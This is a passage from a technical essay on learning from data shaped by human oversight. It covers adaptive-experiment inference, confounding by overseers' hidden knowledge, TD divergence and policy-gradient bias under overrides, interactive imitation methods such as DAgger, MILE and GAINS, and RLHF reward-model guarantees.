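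Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that when no single action is best, several standard algorithms collect data in a way that keeps the ordinary estimate of the difference between two actions from following a normal distribution, even in the limit of large samples. In their simulations, confidence intervals also contained the true difference too rarely when that difference was small compared with the noise. Such small differences are common in practice because people often run experiments to compare actions that seem about equally good.

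Ordinary confidence intervals are valid if the algorithm is stable. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines an algorithm as stable if each action's number of tries grows without limit and, in the long run, stays close to a number that does not depend on chance. In the example above, luck determines whether an action gets 700 tries or 300, so the rule is not stable. An overseer whose first impression determines how often an agent may use an action creates the same instability.

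UCB1 is stable, although its bias fades slowly. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) finds that some algorithms designed to minimize worst-case regret are unstable. Without stability or some other regularity, confidence intervals must be wider. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), intervals for a linear model widen in the worst case by a factor of order √(d log T), where d is the number of coefficients and T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 3.7 for one coefficient and a million steps.

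### Weighting and intervals that hold at every time

Importance weighting, which Monte Carlo methods apply to whole episodes, corrects the bias here by dividing each result by the probability of choosing that action at that step, given the history. Steps on which the agent did something else count as zero. The estimate for action a is

(1/T) Σ 1{A_t = a} R_t / e_t(a)

where A_t and R_t are the action and reward at step t, e_t(a) is the probability, and 1{A_t = a} is 1 if the agent chose a and 0 otherwise. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes this as standard for adaptive experiments.

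Weighting cannot remove the bias in the original two-try example, because the chance of a second try after a failure is zero. Suppose the overseer instead allows a second try after 10% of first failures. Weighting then removes the bias, giving an estimate with an expected value of exactly 0.5, but it introduces rare, very large errors. In 2.5% of records, the first try fails and the second succeeds, so the estimate for that record is (0 + 1/0.1)/2 = 5, even though a success rate cannot exceed 1.

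Hadad and colleagues reduced these errors in two ways. They started from a prediction of each reward and used weighting only to correct that prediction, and they gave less influence to steps where the action was unlikely. In the simplest version, a step's influence is proportional to √e_t(a), which makes every step contribute about the same variance. The estimate is then approximately normal in large samples, so ordinary confidence intervals work.

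This method requires known probabilities that never reach zero and that fall more slowly than 1/t. The interruption schedule that Orseau and Armstrong used to keep Q-learning exploring narrowly fails this requirement, because the chance of trying a low-rated action shrinks as 1/n. A designer may therefore have a guarantee that an estimate converges but be unable to use this method to get a valid interval showing how close it is.

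Zhang and colleagues propose comparing actions within batches. If the rule for choosing actions changes only once a week, each action's probability is constant within a week, so luck in that week cannot affect it. An analyst can calculate the difference between two actions for each week, divide it by that week's standard error, and combine the results. This method still works if a supervisor becomes stricter about both actions by the same amount.

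Both methods assume that the analyst decides in advance when to stop collecting data. An overseer who keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval as data arrive will eventually see it exclude the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so an overseer can check it continuously and stop at any time. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs such sequences with importance weights. A company could then deploy a new policy as soon as the whole interval for its value lies above the old policy's value.

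| Method | Conditions | When the interval is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison within batches (Zhang and colleagues) | Large batches; constant probabilities within a batch, not too close to 0 or 1 | After a planned number of batches |
| Adaptive weighting (Hadad and colleagues) | Known, nonzero probabilities that fall more slowly than 1/t; a stable environment | At a planned sample size |
| Weighted confidence sequence (Waudby-Smith and colleagues) | Known, nonzero probabilities; rewards between 0 and 1 that do not depend on earlier actions | At all times |
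| Confidence sequence for the plain average | Known limits on the rewards or their variance; works with any rule based on recorded results | At all times |

The last method works even after a suspension, but its intervals can stay wide. After a single failure, a valid 95% interval must still include every success rate below 0.95, because an action with a success rate of 0.94, for example, fails on its first try 6% of the time. If the overseer then suspends the action, there are no new data to narrow the interval.

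Weighting also helps when an overseer runs more tests where failures have occurred. Suppose 90% of a robot's trips are on dry floors, with a 1% failure rate, and 10% are on wet floors, with a 20% failure rate. The overall failure rate is 2.9%, but if half of the tests are on wet floors, the unweighted average is 10.5%. Weighting the dry tests by 0.9/0.5 and the wet tests by 0.1/0.5 brings the average back to 2.9%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses the same correction when testing explanations of how AI models work. The tester can use earlier results to decide where to look for failures, but must choose each test before seeing its result and give every relevant case some chance of being chosen.

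### When the overseer sees the ice

Weighting and batching assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. Overseers often know things that aren't in the log, which can cause confounding.

Suppose a vehicle can brake or continue, and there is ice on the road half the time. Only the overseer can see the ice. Braking earns a reward of 1 on ice and 0 otherwise, while continuing earns 0 on ice and 0.8 otherwise. The overseer always forces braking on ice, and the agent chooses between the two actions at random on the remaining steps. The table shows the results over 1,000 steps.

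| | Braking | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Ice (500 steps) | 500 steps, reward 1 | Never happens |
| No ice (500 steps) | 250 steps, reward 0 | 250 steps, reward 0.8 |
| Average in the log | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| True average over all conditions | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The learner concludes that continuing is better. This policy works well while the overseer is present, because the vehicle brakes on ice and continues otherwise, earning 0.9 on average. Once the overseer leaves, continuing earns only 0.4, while braking would earn 0.5. More data of the same kind would not correct the estimates.

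Q-learning's protection against overrides fails here even though the log correctly records the executed actions, because the expected outcome of an action now depends on who chose it. Braking earns a reward of 1 when the overseer chooses it and 0 when the agent does. This violates an assumption that Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call sequential ignorability. It requires that, given the recorded history, the choice of action be independent of the outcomes each possible action would produce.

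The bias arises because hidden information, in this case the ice, affects both the overseer's decision and the reward. If the agent always chose for itself, its choices would be unrelated to the ice, and it would learn the correct averages of 0.5 and 0.4. An overseer who reacted only to recorded events would not bias the estimates either.

The usual corrections don't help. Braking occurs on 75% of logged steps, so weighting by the inverse of that frequency gives 0.5/0.75, or 0.67 again. Deleting the forced steps leaves braking with an average of 0, which is further from the true value.

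The estimates also change with the agent's behaviour. If the agent continues on every step without ice, the only new braking data come from icy steps, where braking earns 1. The average reward for braking then rises above 0.8 and the agent switches to braking, which adds rewards of 0 and lowers the average again. An agent that learns from plain averages while its exploration fades ends up valuing both actions at about 0.8. Neither estimate is correct, and the agent earns 0.8 per step under supervision when it could earn 0.9.

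### What bounds can establish

Confounded data can still put bounds on an action's average reward, just as the approved deliveries put the overall success rate between 54% and 94%. Namkoong and colleagues credit such bounds, which assume only that rewards have known limits, to Charles Manski's 1990 work. Braking earned a total of 500 on the 750 steps where it was used. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it could have earned between 0 and 250 on the other 250 steps, so its true average is between 0.5 and 0.75. The true average for continuing is between 0.2 and 0.95. These ranges overlap too much to show which action is better.

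Sensitivity analysis narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much the hidden information influences decisions. In Namkoong and colleagues' model, this information can change the odds of choosing one action over another by a factor of at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding. No finite Γ fits an overseer who always brakes on ice. If the overseer misses 10% of icy steps and the agent chooses at random on those, the vehicle brakes on 95% of icy steps. The odds of braking are then 19 to 1 on ice and 1 to 1 elsewhere, so Γ is 19.

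Small influences compound over many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues gave an example in which the actions have no effect, but each is slightly more likely to be 1 when a hidden factor will make the episode go well. With Γ = 2, the probability of choosing 1 is 59% in good episodes and 41% in bad ones. After ten decisions, about 97% of the episodes in which every action was 1 are good ones, so a learner would wrongly conclude that always choosing 1 leads to success.

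Useful bounds are easier to obtain if hidden information affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis treatment in which unrecorded illnesses influenced only the first decision about antibiotics. For assumed values of Γ up to 5.6, their method still showed that giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them. A simpler bound showed this only up to 1.75. In oversight, the corresponding case is a supervisor who uses private knowledge to decide whether to start a job, then follows recorded rules.

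In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) derived bounds for tasks that never end. The bounds are sharp, meaning every value inside them is consistent with the data and assumptions. The method requires a limit similar to Γ, rewards that depend only on recorded information, and hidden factors that past actions do not affect. The last condition holds if ice comes and goes at random, but not if it builds up because the vehicle keeps taking the same route. Computing the bounds exactly is hard, so Kallus and Zhou also developed approximations.

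### Recording reasons and randomizing interventions

Better records can make strong assumptions unnecessary. Suppose the log marks which actions the overseer forced. Braking earned an average of 1 on the forced half of the steps. On the other half, the agent chose without seeing the ice, so the steps where it braked are representative of that half, and they earned an average of 0. Braking on every step would therefore earn an average of 0.5. Continuing on every step would earn 0.8 on the unforced half and an unknown amount between 0 and 1 on the forced half, for an overall average between 0.4 and 0.9. A pessimistic learner would compare the lowest possible averages, 0.5 for braking and 0.4 for continuing, and correctly choose to brake.

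If the log also records the ice, and the vehicle later gets a sensor that detects it, the agent can learn to brake on ice and continue otherwise. It would then earn 0.9 without the overseer.

Recorded reasons can be wrong, however, and a learner may not be able to tell from people's choices whether they see outcomes correctly. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied people who misperceive some of the results of their choices. Someone who misses a fifth of all successes treats an option that succeeds 50% of the time as an accurate person would treat one that succeeds 40% of the time, so watching their choices cannot distinguish the two. Biechy and colleagues proved that an active test can detect a different bias, in which people discount results that contradict their beliefs. If an experimenter makes a favoured option fail repeatedly, an accurate person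 abandons it, while a strongly biased person keeps choosing it.

As with the rejected deliveries, randomizing some of the overseer's decisions can reveal the missing outcomes. Suppose the overseer doesn't intervene on a random 4% of steps, chosen regardless of road conditions. Over 10,000 steps, this gives about 200 trials of each action, with expected averages of 0.5 and 0.4. The standard error of the difference is about 0.045, just enough to suggest that braking is better. But the vehicle will also continue on ice about 100 times, so the experiment is acceptable only if these mistakes are harmless or happen in a simulator.

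Ordinary variation in oversight can sometimes replace a deliberate experiment if it serves as an instrumental variable, which influences which action someone takes but has no other connection to the outcome. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of fuel costs, which affect airline ticket sales only by changing the price. Shao developed algorithms that use such variables to learn policies from confounded data.

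A staff rota could serve the same purpose if it is unrelated to the weather. Suppose a strict supervisor forces braking on every icy step and a lenient one on only half of them. The vehicle brakes on 75% of steps under the strict supervisor and 62.5% under the lenient one, with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.575. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in braking gives 0.125/0.125 = 1. This is the benefit of braking on the icy steps where the two supervisors lead to different actions. The benefit over all steps is 0.1, so applying the first figure to the whole road would overestimate the value of braking tenfold.

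## Why the mix of data matters more for neural networks than for tables

Better records and randomized interventions can correct the averages in a table. A neural network has a further problem because it does not keep a separate average for each state. Its estimate for one state depends on how much data it has about the others, and an overseer changes that mix even when every record is accurate.

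### One set of parameters for many states

Function approximation means computing values from a limited set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, instead of storing each value in a table. This lets an agent estimate values for states it has never visited. But each weight affects the estimates for many states, so reducing the error in one state can increase it in another.

In the smallest example, two states are worth 1 and 0, and the learner must describe both with a single number w. If a share d of the data comes from the first state, the average squared error is

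d(1 − w)² + (1 − d)w²

This is smallest when w = d, so the estimate for both states settles at the first state's share of the data.

Suppose a robot's position is worth 1 on the open floor and 0 in a cluttered corner. In either place, the robot can instead call for help, which is worth 0.6, so it should call only in the corner.

| Who decides where the robot goes | Share of data from the open floor | Estimates in a table | Single shared estimate | When the robot calls for help, using the shared estimate |
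|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot alone | 80% | 1 and 0 | 0.8 | Never |
| An overseer who steers it out of the corner | 95% | 1 and 0 | 0.95 | Never |
| An overseer who makes it practise in the corner | 50% | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | Always |

In all three cases the robot keeps visiting both places forever, so the coverage condition holds and more data would not change the result.

Real networks have far more parameters, and a large enough one could fit both places exactly. But states that rarely appear in the data still have little influence on training. This is consistent with Saunders and colleagues' finding that their Pong agent kept forgetting how bad catastrophic actions were.

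### The projected Bellman equation

The mix of data has the same effect when an agent learns values from sampled rewards. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, estimates V(s), the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under a fixed policy. In the linear version, each state has a list of numerical features φ(s), and its estimated value is the weighted sum φ(s)·w. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, the learner updates the weights:

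w ← w + α φ(s) [ r + γ φ(s′)·w − φ(s)·w ]

If the weights settle, the values they produce satisfy the projected Bellman equation:

V = Π_d T V

T is the Bellman update for the fixed policy, so (TV)(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′). Usually no choice of weights can reproduce the result exactly. The projection Π_d therefore picks the closest values that the weights can produce, which are the ones that minimize

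Σ d(s) [ (TV)(s) − φ(s)·w ]²

The data distribution enters through d(s), the share of updates that take place in state s. A table can hold any set of values, so the projection changes nothing and d has no effect on the answer as long as it is positive in every state.

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that linear TD converges with probability 1 if the data come from one endless run of the policy whose value it estimates. The proof uses the average squared error, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The next state then follows the same long-run frequencies as the current one, so looking one step ahead does not increase the error, and discounting shrinks it. The projection onto the linear functions uses the same weights and cannot increase the error either, so the two steps together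 are a contraction, as in the table case.

The values at the fixed point are usually approximate. Their error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any weights could achieve, or ten times at γ = 0.9. Both errors count each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it, so the guarantee allows large mistakes in states the policy rarely visits, which may include the dangerous ones.

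Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* studies learners that divide the states into groups and give each group one value. Its bounds on lost performance are a good reason to weight errors by how often the resulting policy visits each state. Data collected under an overseer may contain those states in quite different proportions.

### How leaving out overridden steps can cause divergence

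Training on data in the wrong proportions can make the weights grow without limit instead of converging. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any sampling frequencies other than the policy's own, linear TD diverges in this way for some task and some set of features.

Leemon Baird published a well-known example in 1995. Several outer states all lead to one central state, and every reward is zero, so weights of zero give the correct values. One weight contributes to the value of every state but counts twice as much in the central one. When the learner updates all states equally often, most updates are to outer states. Each of these raises the shared weight to bring the outer state's value closer to the central state's, which raises the central value even more. An agent following the policy would spend nearly all its time in the central state, where updates push the weight back down.

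Overrides can create the same mismatch. Suppose a robot in a yard always moves to a shed. From the shed, it returns to the yard on 10% of steps and otherwise stays. All rewards are zero and γ = 0.9. The learner represents the yard's value as w and the shed's as 2w. If w is 1, the yard's value is 1 and its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an update there raises w. The shed's value is 2 and its average target is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, so an update there lowers w.

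Without an overseer, the robot makes about ten updates in the shed for each one in the yard, and w falls to zero. Suppose an overseer takes over on half of the steps in the shed and leads the robot back to the yard, and the designer leaves those steps out of the updates. The robot then makes only about 0.9 updates in the shed for each one in the yard, and the upward pushes on w outweigh the downward ones. With α = 0.01, w grows about 15-fold, on average, over 1,000 trips.

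Every transition the designer kept is genuine, and nobody removed one because of its outcome. A table would therefore converge to the correct values.

The designer can restore convergence by keeping the overridden steps, as long as the overseer reacts only to the current state. The data is then on-policy, because the learner is estimating the value of the robot and overseer acting together. The designer can also train the learner on complete returns instead of one-step targets. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explained that this version can converge under any sampling frequencies, though the answer still depends on them. Each return also includes the effects of later overrides.

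Q-learning and Safe Sarsa can ignore overrides because they learn off-policy. This is an advantage with tables, but in a neural network, where states share weights, off-policy learning removes the convergence guarantee.

Even on-policy data may not be enough to make TD converge with a neural network, whose values are not a weighted sum of fixed features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a three-state example in which TD with a nonlinear function approximator diverges on-policy. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with neural networks.

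### Why staying bounded is weaker than converging

An agent keeps changing its policy as it learns how to act, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem does not cover this case unless the policy eventually settles. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* shows that when the policy keeps changing, the weights of a basic form of Sarsa may oscillate but cannot grow without limit.

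Researchers long believed that linear Q-learning could diverge. In 2024, Sean Meyn proved that its weights eventually stay bounded under a particular kind of behaviour policy. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the expected squared size of the weights after enough steps is at most

B₁ ‖w₀‖² / (t + t₀)ᶜ + B₂

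where w₀ is the initial set of weights and the other letters, apart from the step number t, are positive constants. The first term fades, but B₂ remains. If B₂ were 100 and the correct weight were 1, a weight that swung between −10 and 10 forever would satisfy the bound. For the table version, Liu and colleagues proved that the expected error goes to zero.

The result also requires a softmax behaviour policy like that of Nanda and Chen's agent, but one that strongly favours actions with high estimated values, explores only a little at random and becomes less sensitive to the weights as they grow. Baird's example does not contradict the theorem, because the example fixes how often each state is updated. An overseer who often replaces the agent's preferred action also breaks the theorem's assumptions about the data, so even boundedness is no longer guaranteed.

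### When a policy gradient credits the agent with the overseer's action

Policy-gradient methods depend on the mix of actions as well as the mix of states. The basic update is

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, G is the return that followed, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely. An action that the policy rarely chooses gets fewer updates, but each one is larger. These effects balance only if the policy itself determined how often each action occurred.

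Suppose going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives 0.5, and a policy with one parameter currently chooses each half the time. Going right raises the parameter by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and going left lowers it by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With the agent's own data, the average update is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, so the agent learns to go left.

Now suppose an overseer forces the agent to go right on 80% of steps, perhaps because people are working on the left. The agent then goes right on 90% of steps overall, and the average update becomes 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.175. If this continues, the agent learns to always go right, although going left earns twice as much. Many versions of the algorithm subtract the average reward from G. Here, that would change the average update to −0.045, which has the correct sign but is too small.

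The right correction depends on whether the overseer will stay. If the overseer will stay, the designer can credit the action the agent proposed. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) proves that this gives an unbiased gradient when a controller corrects unsafe proposals, provided the correction rule does not depend on the policy's parameters. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) needs the same condition for its safety filter. In the example, the forced steps add nothing to the average update, because they earn 0.5 whatever the agent proposed. The average update is 0.2 × (−0.125) = −0.025, which is the true gradient for an agent that controls only 20% of its steps. The condition on the correction rule fails when the overseer inspects the whole policy before deciding, as in Simulation-Oversight.

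Leaving out the forced steps gives the same average in this example, but the designer must choose what to divide by. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which leaves out steps taken by a recovery controller, shows that dividing by the full batch size is unbiased. Dividing by the number of remaining steps adds a small bias because that number is random. *SafeExplorer* still uses the number of remaining steps because this keeps the size of the updates stable, and it reports a bias of 0.01% to 0.1% in its experiments.

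If the overseer will leave, the designer needs the gradient for the agent acting alone, which requires importance weights. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) points out that weighting each action separately corrects the mix of actions but generally not the mix of states. Like the Monte Carlo methods described earlier, *ExPoSe* (2022) weights whole episodes to correct both, so a few episodes can dominate the update.

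### Imitating an expert on the learner's own states

A learner can also copy the overseer's actions, without estimating values or using rewards. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict what an expert does in the states the expert visits.

A learner trained to imitate an expert can visit different states from the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explained in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs on a share ε of the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. A mistake can happen at any step, and it may lead to unfamiliar states where the learner keeps making mistakes until the end. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

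Their alternative, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. It then runs the learned policy, asks the expert what they would have done in every state it visited, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains on everything. The expert may also control some of the steps, as long as that share fades to zero on average. After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the policies has a total cost of at most

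expert's cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the states that the learned policies visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the middle term is 0.5. If a wrong action cannot be undone, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

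The proof treats each round as a new test of the latest policy. Retraining on all earlier rounds is a "no-regret" method, meaning that the policies' average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Each round tests a policy on the states that policy visits, so at least one policy must do about as well on its own states. The theorem assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, which neural networks do not generally have.

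DAgger also needs expert labels for the states the learner visits, including those where it is doing well. In practice, people often label only the states where they take control, as in HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant. This is easier for the person, but DAgger's guarantee no longer applies because the person chooses which states get labels.

Suppose a robot visits 1,000 states and a person corrects it in 100 of them. After retraining, the network agrees with 99 of the corrections. Its error rate over all 1,000 states could be anywhere from 0.1% to 90.1%.

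Shared parameters can make the missing labels harmful. Suppose the robot should go straight, with a steering angle of 0, in the 900 unlabelled states and turn by 1 in the 100 corrected ones. A learner that outputs the same angle in every state, trained only on the corrections, would turn by 1 everywhere. If it were trained on labels for all 1,000 states, it would turn by 0.1, which is still wrong in the corners but nearly right on the straight.

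If a designer counts every uncorrected action as correct, mistakes that the person missed become examples to copy. Late takeovers cause the same problem, and people in the Q-OIL study tended to step in only after progress had stalled.

### Learning from when people step in

Instead of ignoring uncorrected steps or treating them all as correct, a learner can model why people intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that a person compares the value of their own action with the value they expect from the robot's. The probability of stepping in is

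Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of intervening and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. With c = 1, a person whose own action is better by 2 steps in 84% of the time, while one who sees no difference does so 16% of the time. A step without intervention is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the robot was doing well. MILE trains one network for the robot's policy and another for what the person expects the robot to do.

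Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole. The arm succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three trajectories each, while the other imitation methods improved little. In a study with ten people, MILE's intervention model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. MILE also matched or beat competing methods on four simulated tasks, but the simulated people in those tasks followed the same intervention model that MILE assumes. The model uses only the current state, so it cannot represent people who wait to see whether the robot recovers.

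People's corrections may also be poor. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents SiLRI, a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning and varies the balance by state. It keeps the robot close to the average human action in states where people act consistently, and relies more on the robot's own value estimates where their actions vary widely.

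On eight real-world manipulation tasks, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading reinforcement-learning method needed. HG-DAgger often did better during the first ten minutes but later fell behind. In the task of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% during training as poor corrections accumulated, while SiLRI's reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues then tested the trained robots while moving the objects unexpectedly, with 15 trials per result.

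| Task | HG-DAgger, undisturbed | HG-DAgger, disturbed | SiLRI, undisturbed | SiLRI, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93% | 7% | 100% | 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 67% | 47% |
| Hang a knot | 53% | 27% | 100% | 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87% | 27% | 87% | 80% |

The large drops for HG-DAgger fit the theory, since moving an object takes the robot to states that the corrections did not cover. SiLRI's training data do not match the robot's own policy either, because half of each batch comes from a store of human demonstrations and interventions, regardless of their share of the robot's experience. This speeds up learning from rare successes, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's on-policy guarantee would not apply even if the learner were linear.

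Some methods learn from the timing of interventions instead of the corrective actions, but that timing is inconsistent. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators each watched 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and for one, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

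GAINS gives the robot a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 on the step just before an intervention, so a late takeover puts the penalty on the wrong step. Its critic therefore estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only their average. The robot then compares several actions and picks the one whose worse outcomes have the highest estimated returns.

In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, well ahead of four other methods. Without the cautious choice of actions, the success rate fell by 13.4% and the robot committed 28 more safety violations on average during training. The simulations tested human timing but not human skill, because trained policies supplied the corrective actions. For the two hardest tasks, including the boxes, Zhang and colleagues had trained those policies with GAINS itself. On two real-world tasks with human corrections,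 GAINS reached success rates above 90% within 35 to 60 minutes. However, its penalty makes avoiding interventions part of the robot's goal, which carries the risks described earlier for overrides.

### When asking the expert helps

DAgger's advantage over cloning may depend less on the length of the task than the classical bounds suggest. Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the apparent gap disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, July 2026) identified a different advantage, for learners too simple to copy everything the expert does.

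An expert's policy can be much more complicated than the action values behind it. Suppose in each of 100 states, two ways of grasping an object work equally well, and the expert arbitrarily prefers one. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, but all have the same action values. A learner that has those values can match the expert's reward without copying the expert's preferences.

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one time step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far and queries the expert for actions in the states it reaches. It then repeatedly finds the candidate value function that scores the expert's actions furthest above the learner's, and shifts the learner towards actions that function scores highly. The number of queries it needs depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy.

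They also proved that recorded demonstrations cannot replace these questions. In one family of two-step tasks, there are only two candidate value functions, but any method that learns only from demonstrations needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. Even a learner that can ask questions needs more than the reward function, because that function does not specify which actions lead to the rewarding states.

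In experiments on four standard control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units in each of two layers. Cloning and DAgger did well with learners the same size as the expert but got worse as the learners shrank to as few as 2 units per layer. OVI performed well at every size, although the experiments used a simplified version of it that the theorem does not cover.

Like DAgger, OVI needs an expert who answers in the states the learner reaches. An overseer who speaks up only when something looks wrong provides a different mix of data, which these guarantees do not cover.

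## Language models trained on human feedback

In DAgger and OVI, an expert supplies the right action. People who train language models usually have an easier task, picking the better of two answers written by a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a reward. The answers often come from the model being trained, so the data change as it learns. The judges' choices are the only evidence about which answers are good.

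### The training loop as data collection

In the usual formulation, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the language model is the policy. Each task ends after one action, so the learner does not have to estimate the values of later states.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the loop used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Existing models write several answers to each prompt, and a person ranks them. The developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to these rankings. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write higher-scoring answers. The improved model can write the next batch of answers for people to judge.

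Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a judge prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

where r is the judge's hidden reward. If the rewards are equal, the judge picks each answer half the time. A difference of 1 raises the better answer's share to 73%, and a difference of 5 raises it to 99.3%. Comparisons reveal only differences, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

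The reinforcement-learning step maximizes

average score − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y sampled from π. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

Oversight shapes the data throughout this loop. Developers decide which answers to compare, and the reward model must extrapolate to the rest. They may also discard some of the judges' verdicts. Suppose three judges independently compare each pair, each prefers answer A to answer B with probability 0.6, and the developers keep only unanimous verdicts. All three judges pick A in 21.6% of cases and B in 6.4%, so 77% of the remaining verdicts favor A. The fitted difference in reward is then 1.22 instead of 0.41, and with the same β, training shifts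 the log of the odds between A and B three times as far as it should.

If the standards for judging answers change, the judges' earlier and later preferences can cancel out. For example, if detailed answers win 73% of 1,000 comparisons under one set of guidelines and 27% of another 1,000 after the guidelines change, a reward model fitted to all 2,000 learns that detail makes no difference. Another problem is that judges may see only part of what the model did.

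### A guarantee for learning from comparisons

Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear reward models, which score an answer as a weighted sum of d fixed features. The features could come from a language model whose last layer the developers have removed. The method considers every set of weights that is plausible given n comparisons, then picks the policy whose worst-case reward across those weights is highest. If the comparisons vary every feature, this policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

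c κ √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is a constant. The number γ is small when rewards can differ widely, because judgments that are nearly certain reveal little about the size of a difference. Judges pick the better answer 99.3% of the time if the difference is 5 and 99.8% of the time if it is 6.

The coverage term κ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's answers. If differences in separate features are uncorrelated across the comparisons, it is

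κ = √(Σ x_i² / σ_i²)

where x_i is how far the best policy's average answer differs from some baseline answer in feature i, and σ_i² is the average squared difference in that feature between the two answers in a comparison.

Suppose the best policy's answers differ from the baseline only in citing a source, which counts as a difference of 1. If every comparison pairs an answer that cites a source with one that doesn't, κ is 1. If only 1% of comparisons do, κ is √(1/0.01) = 10, and getting the same bound takes 100 times as many comparisons. If none do, the data give no information about the value of citing sources.

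Like the coverage coefficient for offline learning, κ concerns only one good policy. It is less strict in one respect, because the best answers need not appear in the data as long as the comparisons vary those answers' features. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the bound's dependence on κ, d and n by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee depends on pessimism, but the usual method fits a single best reward model and trains the policy to maximize its scores. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which the usual method's average loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above one, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

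A simpler example shows how a single comparison can do this. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0.1, 0 and −1, and judges compare A with B many times but B with C only once. The judge has a 27% chance of picking C. If that happens, the best-fitting reward model scores C as high as it can, and the policy learns to write C. The expected loss is at least 0.27 × 1.1, or about 0.3, and another million comparisons between A and B would not reduce it. A pessimistic learner would subtract a large margin from C's score and choose A.

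Developers cannot easily run the pessimistic method on a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, doubt that the penalty is strong enough. If the reference model writes a certain answer once in a million times and the trained model writes it 10% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 1.06, even though the answer has become 100,000 times more common. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiments, the trained models had KL divergences between 27 and 69.

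### How a reward model can be accurate and still mislead

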